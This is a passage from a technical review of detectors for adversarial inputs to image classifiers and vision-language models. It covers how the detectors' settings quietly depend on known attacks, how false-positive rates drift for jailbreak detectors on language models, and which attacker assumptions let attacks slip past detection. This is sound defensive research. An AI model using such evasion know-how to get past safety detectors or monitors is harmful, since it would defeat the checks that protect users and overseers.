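Here kᵢ is the number of neighbours from class i, and πᵢ is the share that class i usually has. T is zero if the counts match the usual shares exactly, and it grows as they diverge. Because a typical T at one layer may be extreme at another, JTLA converts each T into a p-value, the share of clean "automobile" images with a T at least as large. It then combines the p-values across layers using Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms.

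JTLA repeats this for each class the image might really belong to. If an attacker has altered a picture of a bird so that the classifier calls it an automobile, its neighbours should be unusual for an automobile but fairly normal for a bird. The final score is therefore

log( largest combined p-value among the other classes / combined p-value for the predicted class )

and the designer sets the threshold from the scores of clean images. Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, which is unlikely for layers of the same network. This doesn't spoil the false-positive rate, because the threshold comes from actual clean scores and not from the theory.

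Raghuram and colleagues choose two settings using only clean images. They describe k as the only hyperparameter and set it to n^0.4, rounded up, where n is the number of clean images, so k is 37 for 8,000 images. They also reduce each layer's features to fewer dimensions, choosing the number from 20 candidates by how well a nearest-neighbour classifier then classifies clean images.

The designer still has to decide which layers to read, what to measure at each one, and how to combine the results. Raghuram and colleagues' own code offers five different layer statistics. They compared several versions of JTLA on attacks, using average precision, which summarises across thresholds how many of the flagged images are really adversarial:

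| Version of JTLA | SVHN, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method, all listed layers | 73.8 | 77.1 | 96.6 |
| Harmonic mean of p-values instead | 73.0 | 76.1 | 96.5 |
| Logits only | 63.5 | 74.0 | 96.6 |
| No comparison with the other classes | 70.8 | 74.9 | 96.2 |

The choice of formula hardly matters here, but using only the logits lowers the detector's score by ten points against PGD on SVHN, though it makes no difference against C&W on CIFAR-10. Raghuram and colleagues point out that C&W is designed around the logits. A detector designer who expected only C&W attacks could reasonably ignore the other layers.

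There is some evidence that they did not choose the final version by its results on these attacks. Their main version also includes p-values for pairs of layers, although leaving the pairs out gave a slightly higher average precision in all four tests where they tried it.

Raghuram and colleagues' comparison with other detectors also fits the Neyman–Pearson argument. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a detector called Odds, which measures how noise changes the differences between logits, did best against C&W. JTLA and the Mahalanobis detector did best against PGD. They suggest that Odds does well on C&W because C&W works by changing those same differences.

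#### Votes from random projections

Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, avoid weighting layers by reading only one, the last before the classification layer. They average the features of each class's clean images to get a prototype for the class. For each new image, they then

1. multiply its features and all the prototypes by a matrix of random numbers, which reduces them from 512 dimensions to 16;
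2. record which class's prototype is now nearest;
3. repeat this with eight different random matrices; and
4. flag the image if the most common class gets less than a share α of the eight votes.

Random projections roughly preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so a clean image that is much closer to its own prototype than to any other should get nearly the same vote every time. Drenkow and colleagues expect the votes for an attacked image to vary more, because the features the attacker manipulated count for more in some projections than in others.

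A designer can choose α from clean images alone by looking at false alarms, but only coarsely. With eight votes, the winning share is always a multiple of one eighth, so only a handful of false-positive rates are available. Drenkow and colleagues also tested only on images that the classifier labels correctly before any attack. Clean images that it mislabels probably lie between prototypes and would split the vote, so an operator should expect more false alarms than in those tests.

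When calibrated on about 400 clean images, the random-projection detector had an AUC between roughly 0.92 and 0.98 on untargeted attacks against CIFAR-10 and SVHN classifiers. To test older detectors on the same terms, Drenkow and colleagues replaced the attack-trained part of the LID and Mahalanobis detectors with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around clean examples. Against PGD on one CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUC was 0.53 for LID, 0.55 for Mahalanobis and 0.96 for random projections.

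The older scores may still be useful without attacks. With ten times as many clean images, the Mahalanobis version rose to 0.86, while the LID version stayed at 0.53. The Mahalanobis detector has to estimate the covariance matrix of 512 features, and 400 images are too few even to make that matrix invertible. The one-class method may also be a poor replacement for the fitted weights.

The designer still has to choose the layer, the number of projections and the number of dimensions. More projections work better, at least up to 32, so the only drawback is the extra computation. The number of dimensions is harder to choose. Going from 16 dimensions to 128 lowered the AUC against PGD from 0.96 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.96 to 0.78 on SVHN. Drenkow and colleagues measured these drops using attacks, and they do not give a rule for choosing 16 dimensions from clean data alone.

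When the attacker chose the wrong label in advance, the detector's AUC fell to about 0.87 for most attacks and to 0.52–0.53 for FGSM, which is close to guessing. The designer could not have predicted these drops from the clean calibration.

#### Defaults from statistics

A designer can also take settings from existing practice, as Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) do in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. The paper concerns attacks that replace a few words of a text to change how a language model classifies it. They fit a Gaussian to each class, as the Mahalanobis detector does, and flag texts whose features have a low likelihood under the predicted class.

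Fitting the Gaussian directly to the 768-dimensional features works poorly. The clean training texts barely vary in some directions, so tiny errors in the estimate have enormous effects on the likelihood. Yoo and colleagues therefore use kernel principal component analysis to find the directions (including curved ones) in which the features vary most, and keep the top 100. Outliers among the training texts can still distort the Gaussian, so they fit it to the subset of texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, in effect the most tightly packed group. The subset's size is the algorithm's standard default, a little over half the texts.

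This detector had the highest AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of data set, attack and language model. With BERT as the classifier and a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 97% of long IMDB film reviews altered by TextFooler, an attack that substitutes words of similar meaning. It caught 66% of the altered film reviews from SST-2, which are much shorter.

Yoo and colleagues kept 100 dimensions throughout because the number had little effect on performance. They had to test on attacks to learn this, but a setting that barely affects the result can't give the detector much information about them. The choice of kernel mattered more. Replacing the nonlinear kernel with ordinary principal component analysis, without the outlier step, reduced the detection rate for TextFooler on IMDB from 96% to 90%. They had reasons for choosing the nonlinear kernel that did not depend on attacks, but the evidence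 that it was the right choice came from tests on attacks.

Which detector performs better also depends on the attack. Yoo and colleagues compared their density detector with FGWS, which looks for rare words. They tuned FGWS's frequency threshold on examples of each attack. On SST-2 with BERT, FGWS caught 80% of texts altered by an attack called PWWS, and the density detector caught 54%. Against BAE, which uses a language model to suggest replacements and so tends to avoid rare words, FGWS caught 35% and the density detector caught 48%.

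### A detector that describes attacks in words

The CLIP-based detector that Krakover and colleagues released in June 2026 doesn't use the classifier at all and needs no network training. It uses CLIP, the ten prompts and a rule for combining the similarities, all of which its designers choose in advance.

The detector derives its rule from the 200 clean images. For each prompt, it rescales the images' similarities to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then finds the first principal component, the direction in which the ten similarities vary most across these images. A new image's score is its position along that direction.

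The Neyman–Pearson argument gives no reason to expect this direction to be the right one. Clean images might vary most in a direction that attacks don't affect. The component's sign is also arbitrary, although a designer could choose it without using attacked images by assuming that they would look more like the prompts.

In practice, the detector worked well on several attacks. These are its AUCs, as percentages, on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

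| Classifier under attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | C&W | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| ResNet34 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| DeiT-Small | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.8 | 95.4 | 97.9 | 62.8 | 63.5 |

Krakover and colleagues say the results are weaker on C&W and DeepFool because these attacks mostly alter pixels along the edges of objects, whereas FGSM and PGD add something like noise. Most of the prompts describe noise, corrupted pixels and similar damage, so they amount to a guess about what attacks look like. An older method, a wavelet estimate of the noise in an image, is even more biased towards noise. It scored 99.6% on FGSM against Wide-ResNet, matching the CLIP detector, but 50% on C&W.

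The guess also relied partly on attacks, since the designers chose the prompts by validation performance. "A noisy image" separated attacked from clean images badly for every attack, but it seems as reasonable as "An image with noise", so a designer with only clean images might easily have included it.

They also tried four ways of combining the ten similarities on a validation set of clean images and seven attacks. The principal component averaged 92.5%, the maximum 91.5%, the mean 91.0% and the minimum 83.6%. The top three were close, so someone who had chosen the mean without looking at attacks would have done almost as well.

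The validation results for the principal component are identical, to two decimal places, to the main results for DeiT-Small on all seven attacks. This would be very unlikely if the images were different, so Krakover and colleagues probably chose the combining rule on the same images that they used to report its performance. The results for the other three classifiers are less affected by this overlap, but they involve the same seven attacks. The detector is zero-shot in that it is not fitted to attack examples, but its tests do not show how well it would detect an attack that played no part in its design.

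### Choosing a detector without labels

People who look for machine faults or transaction fraud have the same problem, because they often have plenty of normal data but few labelled anomalies. If they had found a reliable way to choose a detector without labels, designers of detectors of adversarial inputs could use it.

*A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven strategies for choosing a detector using only the input data and the candidate detectors' scores. The 297 candidates were built from eight kinds of detector with various settings, and the strategies were tested on 39 tasks. None of the strategies was useful in practice, and the detectors they selected were only about as good as a state-of-the-art detector with random settings. This is discouraging for adversarial detection, because the unlabelled data in ordinary outlier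 detection usually contain the outliers, whereas a clean calibration set contains no attacks.

The problem remains open. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) says that existing selection methods have limited benefit. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to select sound detectors on a substitute validation set failed. Some researchers use labels instead. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) acknowledges that its "unsupervised" detectors are not truly unsupervised, because their hyperparameters were chosen partly with labels.

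Other papers choose settings using only normal data. *Cross-Machine Anomaly Detection Leveraging Pre-trained Time-series Model* (2026) leaves its labelled faults out of the validation set to avoid fitting the detector to known kinds of failure. It chooses hyperparameters with a measure called the Expected Anomaly Gap, computed from the top tenth of the training scores. This measure can eliminate some bad settings, but it cannot solve the two-score problem. The detectors based on A, on B and on their weighted sum have identical score distributions on clean images, so the measure would rate them equally.

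#### Making artificial anomalies

A more promising approach is to create the missing examples artificially, so that no real anomalies are needed. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) divides a set of normal images in two and turns one part into artificial anomalies. CutPaste makes local changes by moving patches around, while DiffStyle uses a diffusion model to transfer the style of one image to another. The researchers then pick the detector that best separates the artificial anomalies from the untouched images.

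Choosing settings with artificial anomalies means assuming the numerator of the Neyman–Pearson ratio. If the artificial anomalies raise A but real attacks raise B, the designer will confidently pick the detector that catches only 5% of real attacks. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), a paper on sounds inside electric cars, mentions the same risk when real anomalies differ greatly from the artificial ones.

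In adversarial detection, it is also hard to draw a line between artificial anomalies and attacks. Anyone with clean images and a classifier can make FGSM images, and Lee and colleagues did so to tune their Mahalanobis detector. Those images came entirely from clean data, but tuning on them still favours detecting attacks that resemble FGSM. A designer who tunes on random noise or blurred patches makes a different assumption about the attack, which may be broader or just less accurate.

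*Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) offers a way to check the assumption. Training on artificially altered images works well when the alterations mimic the real anomalies, so the method adjusts the alterations until the altered training images resemble a set of unlabelled validation images, some of which are anomalous. Across 41 tasks, it clearly outperformed methods whose settings were tuned by hand without labels. But it works because the validation images include real anomalies. An operator could try the same with unlabelled live traffic, but only after attacks had begun, and the attacker would have some control over what that traffic contained.

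The remaining option is to state the assumption openly. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* recommends choosing a detector according to the type of anomaly expected. For example, if anomalies are likely to be unusual only compared with their immediate neighbours, a designer should use a method that compares local densities rather than one that models the data as a whole. The designer can then no longer claim that the detector catches everything, but others can test whether the assumption holds.

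### When live traffic differs from the calibration data

The threshold is the only setting that clean data determine, and even that assumes later clean inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. If they don't, a threshold that flags 5% of the calibration inputs can't be expected to flag about 5% of later clean inputs.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, November 2026) tested this on five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot produce content it would normally refuse to. Four of the detectors use a language model's internal activity, and the fifth measures perplexity, or how improbable the text is. Some of them use examples of harmful prompts to compute their scores, so not all are unsupervised, but the test still applies here because the thresholds came only from harmless prompts.

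The researchers set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to harmless prompts that real users had typed, from a collection called ToxicChat:

| Detector | False-positive rate on ToxicChat, across four language models |
|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% |
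| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain some of the excess, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone should rarely push the false-positive rate above about 9%. They also recalibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, which gave a lower false-positive rate than Dolly, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model. The WildChat prompts were labelled automatically, so some of those marked harmless may be attacks, but removing the ones with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

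The effect may differ in size for image classifiers, but its cause also applies to them. Photographs taken with a new camera or compressed more heavily could also shift a detector's scores on clean inputs. I-defender's results on CIFAR-10 already showed signs of a gap between training and test images from the same collection.

Tehabsim and colleagues found that calibrating MTK on real traffic brought its false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it then caught fewer attacks. On the language model Llama-2, its average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 97% to 57%. Much of the higher detection rate had come from a threshold that also flagged 24% of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

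Small errors in the threshold can also greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. For one kind of jailbreak, which adds a specially built suffix to the prompt, MTK's AUC on Llama-2 was 94%. It caught only 11% of these prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, but all of them at 7.6%, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the stricter threshold. A designer with only harmless prompts could not have known this and might have seen no reason to prefer one rate to the other.

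Real traffic may already contain attacks that nobody has noticed. If they score highly and the operator treats them as clean, they push the threshold up. Suppose 2% of the calibration inputs are such attacks. A threshold that flags the top 5% then flags only about 3% of clean inputs, and it misses any attacks that score between this threshold and the lower one that clean data alone would give.

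## How can hidden dependence on known attacks be tested?

Designers may have chosen a detector's settings by how well it caught particular attacks. Other researchers can look for this dependence in the published method, and can measure it by changing the settings or the attacks and seeing how far performance falls. Each test misses some kinds of dependence, so they work best together.

### Tracing and sweeping the settings

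The easiest test is to list every setting in the detector with the data used to choose it. For the Mahalanobis detector, the class means come from clean images, while the noise size and the layer weights come from attacked ones. If the paper gives no source for a setting, the reader should ask for one. The list doesn't show how much each setting matters, and it leaves out designs the researchers tried and abandoned.

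To see how much a setting matters, the tester can vary it over a wide range while holding the others fixed, and plot the detection rate for each attack along with the false-positive rate. If the curves are flat, the designer can't have gained much by tuning it. If different attacks need different values, no single value will do well against all of them.

AmI, a detector of adversarial inputs to face-recognition networks, shows why both tests are useful. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) object that many defences require prior knowledge of the attack. AmI finds the neurons that respond to visible features such as eyes and noses, strengthens them, weakens the rest, and flags the image if this changes which person the network identifies. The researchers report an average detection rate of 94% over seven attacks, with a false-positive rate of 9.91%.

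The strengthening depends on a setting called β, and a smaller β strengthens the neurons more. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, found no definition of β in the original paper. With the default of 60 they could not reproduce the published detection rates, but they could when they chose β separately for each attack:

| Attack | Published | β = 60 | β chosen for the attack |
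|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the image (two versions) | 97%, 98% | 19%, 40% | 97%, 98% (β = 8 for both) |
| Patch shaped like glasses (two versions) | 85%, 85% | 36%, 44% | 85%, 85% (β = 19 and 16.5) |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 91% (β = 12) |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 90% (β = 14) |

Ma and Ye conclude that the high published rates came from tuning β. The exact matches are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because if the detection rate climbs from 19% to 97% as β falls from 60 to 8, some value in between will match almost any published figure. Ma and Ye also found that AmI's results changed with the operating system and software framework, which might explain part of the gap at β = 60.

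Their sweep also shows why the false-positive rate belongs on the plot. With β = 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 C&W images that had fooled the network, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 attacked images (92%) for which the network still named the right person. With β = 60, it flagged only 10 of 4,251 such images. Although the attack had altered these images, a detector that flags 92% of them would probably flag many clean ones too.

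### Tuning on one attack and testing on others

A transfer test measures dependence on a particular attack directly:

1. Choose every setting using one attack, by the same method the designers used.
2. Freeze the settings.
3. Test the detector on other attacks.
4. Compare the results with those of a version tuned on each of these attacks.

The last step matters because a low score on C&W could just mean that C&W is hard to detect.

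Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, ran this test on the LID and Mahalanobis detectors and two others. One uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM) at each layer, with two settings, including the kernel width, chosen using labelled attacks. The other is an ensemble that combines the layer scores of LID, Mahalanobis and the SVM detector. All four detectors learn their layer weights from attacked images.

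They trained two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which gave them six classifiers. They first tuned each detector on the attack it would have to detect, and then on FGSM alone. Averaged over the six classifiers, the AUC changed as follows:

| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 96.1 → 73.4 | 83.0 → 71.5 | 82.9 → 76.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.6 → 97.4 | 88.1 → 80.0 | 91.9 → 87.3 |
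| One-class SVM | 98.6 → 97.5 | 88.3 → 83.1 | 93.0 → 90.3 |
| Ensemble | 99.4 → 91.2 | 90.6 → 81.4 | 94.7 → 88.8 |

The choice of tuning attack also changed which detector looked best. The ensemble had the highest AUC in all 18 combinations of classifier and attack when Craighero and colleagues tuned it on the same attack they tested it on, but in only 7 when they tuned it on FGSM. The ensemble has three times as many weights to fit as any of its parts, so it can adapt more closely to the tuning attack. They acknowledge that choosing the weights may be complex or even unfeasible when the attack is unknown.

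Lee and colleagues had earlier run the same comparison on the same architectures and data sets. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC averaged 98.6 on BIM, 88.1 on DeepFool and 91.9 on C&W when they tuned it on each attack, and 97.9, 80.8 and 90.4 when they tuned it on FGSM. LID's AUC fell further, from 96.1 to 81.9 on BIM and from 83.3 to 70.5 on DeepFool. They conclude that the Mahalanobis detector can accurately detect these more complex attacks after training on FGSM. This is fair for BIM and most of the C&W results, but less so for DeepFool.

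The averages also hide large differences between classifiers. On DeepFool images made from SVHN photographs, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell from 95.1 to 93.5 with DenseNet and from 95.7 to 72.2 with ResNet. Testing only DenseNet would have shown almost no dependence on the tuning attack.

Even the same test can produce different results in different studies. With DenseNet on CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues found that LID tuned on FGSM had an AUC of 68.6 on BIM. Craighero and colleagues found an AUC of 31.5, which means LID usually scored clean inputs as more adversarial than attacked ones. Both groups found an AUC of about 98 when they tuned LID on BIM itself.

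### Why passing a transfer test is weak evidence

A detector may do well on a held-out attack because that attack resembles the one used for tuning. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments the two changed the images by almost the same amount. With DenseNet, the average L∞ change was 0.21 for FGSM and 0.22 for BIM, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for C&W. A detector that mainly reacts to that amount of noise could do well when tuned on FGSM and tested on BIM, but still miss C&W.

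Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, found a detector that behaves much like this. They trained three detectors on FGSM and tested them on seven other attacks. One uses natural scene statistics, which are regularities that ordinary photographs tend to share. Their own, the Transport detector, tracks how an image's features change from one block of the network to the next. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%:

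| Test attack | Scene statistics, trained on the test attack | Scene statistics, trained on FGSM | Transport, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD | 94.3% | 92.1% | 89.3% |
| BIM | 95.0% | 93.9% | 96.0% |
| AutoAttack | 88.8% | 51.8% | 85.1% |
| DeepFool | 99.8% | 51.4% | 91.0% |
| C&W | 93.9% | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 52.1% | 93.0% |
| Boundary attack | 92.1% | 59.9% | 90.9% |

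In Karkar and colleagues' tests on held-out attacks, the scene-statistics detector did well on Auto-PGD and BIM but was barely better than guessing on four of the other five, although it could detect them all after training on them. Holding out only Auto-PGD and BIM would have hidden this weakness. The Transport detector passed a much harder test, but its accuracy varied more on CIFAR-100, where it was 73% on AutoAttack and 78% on C&W.

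Designers can make the test harder by holding out whole families of attacks, so that nothing closely related to a test attack influences the detector's settings. It isn't always obvious which attacks are related. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, used PGD to make two sets of adversarial examples on a simple two-class problem. One set used the usual cross-entropy loss, which pushed points well into the wrong class, and the other used Gini impurity, which pushed them towards the region where the classifier was least certain. A detector trained on the Gini examples was 87% accurate on them but only 63% accurate on the cross-entropy examples. A detector trained on the cross-entropy examples was 71% accurate on them and 62% accurate on the Gini examples. The two sets also had different budgets, so the choice of loss may not fully explain these drops.

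A transfer test also doesn't account for design choices made before it began. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* includes early transfer results for a supervised detector, but the detector used one layer for DeepFool and another for all other attacks. Those results therefore don't show how well a single fixed design would have done. The same problem arises whenever designers compare layers or formulas on all of their attacks and then hold some out for the test.

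### Replacing and freezing the tuned settings

A tester can also measure what the attack images contributed by replacing every attack-tuned setting with a value from clean images or a fixed rule, then reporting results for both versions of the detector. For the Mahalanobis detector, this could mean adding no noise, putting the layer scores on a common scale and weighting them equally.

The loss in performance may overstate the detector's dependence on attacks, because the replacement may be a bad one. Drenkow and colleagues' clean-only version of the Mahalanobis detector, for example, improved greatly once they gave it more clean images. Trying several replacements gives a fairer estimate. The test can also miss dependence, because the tester won't replace a setting they wrongly believe came from clean data.

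Replacing a setting tuned on known attacks with one chosen without them sometimes doesn't reduce a detector's performance. Craighero and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector's noise size separately for each of their 24 combinations of classifier and attack. In 8 of them the best value was zero, which a designer who had never seen an attack could also have chosen.

Testers can check whether a detector's settings need retuning by keeping them fixed across data sets and architectures. They choose the settings on one data set and one classifier, then use the same values elsewhere and refit only the parts that learn from clean data. If a setting has to change each time, each change gives the designer another opportunity to tune on attacks.

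The number of neighbours, k, in the LID detector is a possible example. These are the values that Craighero and colleagues found best on their validation sets, with DenseNet first and ResNet second:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 60, 80 | 90, 90 | 90, 80 |
| BIM | 90, 90 | 90, 90 | 80, 30 |
| DeepFool | 20, 20 | 80, 80 | 20, 20 |
| C&W | 20, 50 | 70, 90 | 20, 20 |

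For DeepFool, the best k was the same for both architectures but four times as large on CIFAR-100 as on the other data sets. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, the best k ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the attack. The table doesn't show how much performance the detector would lose with the wrong k. If the AUC hardly changes between 20 and 90, these differences could be mostly chance. Measuring the AUC across a range of k values would settle this.

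A detector that passes a freezing test may still depend on known attacks. If the tester uses the same attacks on every data set, settings that suit those attacks will keep working.

### Scoring by the worst attack for each input

Researchers usually test a detector on several attacks and report a separate score for each. This understates the risk if different attacks evade the detector on different inputs. Suppose three attacks each fool the classifier and evade the detector on 10% of inputs. An attacker who can choose among them succeeds on 10% of inputs if all three work on the same ones, but on 30% if they work on entirely different ones.

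*New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes a tool for combining attacks, warns that reporting only the most successful attack can understate the true error rate by almost 100 percentage points. For example, if each of 100 attacks succeeded on a different 1% of inputs, the reported error rate would be 1%, even though every input was vulnerable to one of the attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends finding the most effective attack for each input before averaging. This allows a direct comparison of two defences even when each does better against a different attack, as long as both are tested under the same threat model.

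MEAD, the evaluation method of Granese and colleagues, applies this idea to detectors. For each clean image, they make several adversarial versions with the same norm and budget and discard any that fail to fool the classifier. The detector succeeds on that image only if it flags all the remaining versions. The attacks use four objectives: cross-entropy, Gini impurity and two measures of how far the classifier's output has moved.

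They tested three detectors they had trained on PGD images with a small L∞ budget, and two that needed only clean images. One of those two, feature squeezing, simplifies an image, for example by reducing its colour depth, and checks whether the classifier's output changes. This table gives each detector's false-positive rate when it caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10, averaged over seven L1 budgets (L1 is the sum of all the pixel changes). Flagging images at random would give a false-positive rate of 95%.

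| Detector | Training images | Cross-entropy only | Gini only | All four objectives (MEAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene statistics | Clean and attacked | 75.7% | 78.2% | 81.6% |
| Kernel density with uncertainty | Clean and attacked | 88.6% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| LID | Clean and attacked | 82.1% | 49.9% | 95.4% |
| Feature squeezing | Clean | 25.1% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| MagNet | Clean | 93.5% | 93.2% | 93.7% |

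Feature squeezing looks much better than the other detectors against the usual cross-entropy attack, but most of its lead disappears when the attacker can also use Gini impurity. LID does worse against all four objectives together than against any one of them, so attacks with different objectives must evade it on different images.

Feature squeezing did slightly better against all four objectives than against Gini alone, which seems impossible because the four include Gini. Granese and colleagues explain that the two scores cover different images. If the Gini attack fails to fool the classifier, the Gini score leaves that image out, but the MEAD score, which covers all four objectives, includes it if another attack succeeds. When the detector catches that other attack, the image improves the detector's MEAD score. A tester can avoid this by measuring the share of all attacked images for which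 at least one attack both fools the classifier and evades the detector. At a fixed threshold, adding attacks can never lower that share.

Training on attacks gave detectors no clear advantage under MEAD. On CIFAR-10, the detectors trained on attacks had AUCs of 71.8 (scene statistics), 64.0 (LID) and 53.0 (kernel density with uncertainty), averaged over all groups of attacks, compared with 66.4 for feature squeezing and 64.6 for MagNet, which were not trained on attacks. On MNIST, MagNet did best, at 93.4.

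MEAD's score depends on which attacks the tester includes, and a larger collection usually makes the detector look worse. MEAD also assumes the attacker picks the best attack for each image, which may require feedback from the detector. But it is lenient in using only static attacks.

### A recent detector for vision-language models

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports several of these tests on its detector, SAEgis, which makes it a good example. SAEgis protects vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the activity of one of the model's layers as 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. SAEgis counts how many features from a chosen set of 256 are active and flags the image if the count is too high.

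Tracing the settings gives this list:

| Setting | What fixed it |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Training to reproduce the model's activity on a general image collection |
| The 256 features | Comparison of 800 clean and 100 attacked images |
| Number of features, and which layers to read | Preliminary tests on an attack called FOA-Attack |
| Threshold | 100 other clean images, with a 2% target for false positives |

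The third row affects how to read the transfer results. In the cross-attack test, the designers chose the features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested the detector on M-Attack and FOA-Attack. But they had already used FOA-Attack to help choose the layers and the number of features. M-Attack isn't fully independent either, since the features it activates in the early layers overlap almost completely with those FOA-Attack activates.

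With that caveat, the cross-attack results are strong for the version that combines three layers. These are the detection rates for M-Attack on three image collections, two of everyday images and one of medical images:

| Version of SAEgis | Attack used to choose features | NIPS17 | LLaVA | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | M-Attack | 95% | 86% | 79% |
| One layer | SSA-CWA | 35% | 58% | 30% |
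| Three layers | M-Attack | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Three layers | SSA-CWA | 99% | 99% | 90% |

The choice of layers therefore strongly affects how well the detector transfers. A cleaner test would have chosen the layers using SSA-CWA alone.

In the cross-domain test, the designers chose the features and the threshold on one collection and tested the detector on another. When they moved the three-layer version from medical images to NIPS17, it caught every attack. However, the published precision implies that it also flagged 22 of 100 clean images in the FOA-Attack test, far above the 2% target. In the SSA-CWA test it flagged only about 3. The threshold came from clean images in both cases, so the difference must come from the features, which were chosen using examples of each attack. Attack examples can therefore affect the false-positive rate even when the threshold is set using only clean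 images.

The designers also tried the autoencoder's reconstruction error, a score that needs no attack examples, and found negligible differences between clean and attacked images. By contrast, features chosen using just 10 attacked images gave an F1 score of about 80% in one cross-domain test. Another score that needs no attack examples might work better than reconstruction error.

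## What limits on the attacker do these detectors assume?

A detector designed without attack images at any stage may still catch only certain kinds of attack, usually because its design assumes something about how attackers behave. The table lists five such assumptions, each with a way to break it that doesn't require the attacker to know about the detector.

| Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|
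| The attacker uses an algorithm from a known list | Using a different algorithm |
| The attacker makes the smallest change that works | Continuing after the label has changed |
| The attacker aims for a particular confidence | Choosing another value of κ |
| The attacker keeps changes small in one particular norm | Concentrating the change in fewer pixels, or spreading it over more |
| The attacker sends many similar queries | Making the adversarial example on another network and sending it once |

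### A list of algorithms

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, use saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score of the class the classifier has chosen. For each class, they train an autoencoder on the saliency maps of clean images. The detector flags a new image if the autoencoder reproduces its map badly. Training uses no attack images, and Ko and Lim call the method "attack-agnostic".

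Their threat model, however, describes the attacker by algorithm, as someone who uses leading methods "such as" FGSM, PGD and MIM. MIM, the momentum iterative method, is a version of FGSM that takes many steps and carries part of each step's direction over to the next. On MNIST, the only data set they used, the detector's average AUC at a budget of 0.1 was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for both PGD and MIM.

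A limit on an attacker determines which adversarial examples the attacker may submit. For example, a limit might require that no pixel change by more than 0.1, which anyone with the original image can check. A list of algorithms doesn't set a limit, because an algorithm is a way of searching for adversarial examples. Nobody can make attackers search with PGD, and another search may find adversarial examples within the same limit that PGD would never reach. Granese and colleagues' experiments with Gini impurity showed that changing only the attack's objective can be enough to get past a detector.

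The phrase "such as" suggests that Ko and Lim meant their list as examples. But all three methods change pixels according to the gradient of the classifier's loss, and the tests measured all three in L∞. C&W and DeepFool were several years old by 2021 and work differently. The detector might catch them too, but these results are little evidence that it would.

### One norm, or one set of images

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors on C&W images made without regard to any detector, and six did much worse than their designers had reported. One of the ten, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image by its position along a series of directions, ordered from the one in which the training images vary most to those in which they hardly vary. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial examples have unusually large values along the last directions.

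Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always zero because the digits sit in the middle of the image. The last 74 of the 784 directions consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Attacks tend to make some border pixels slightly positive, which makes the attacks detectable. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images on CIFAR-10, where the photographs fill the whole frame.

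The PCA detector works only if the images have an unused region and the attacker alters it. Even on MNIST, where that region is the border, an attack that changes only a few pixels could miss it by chance.

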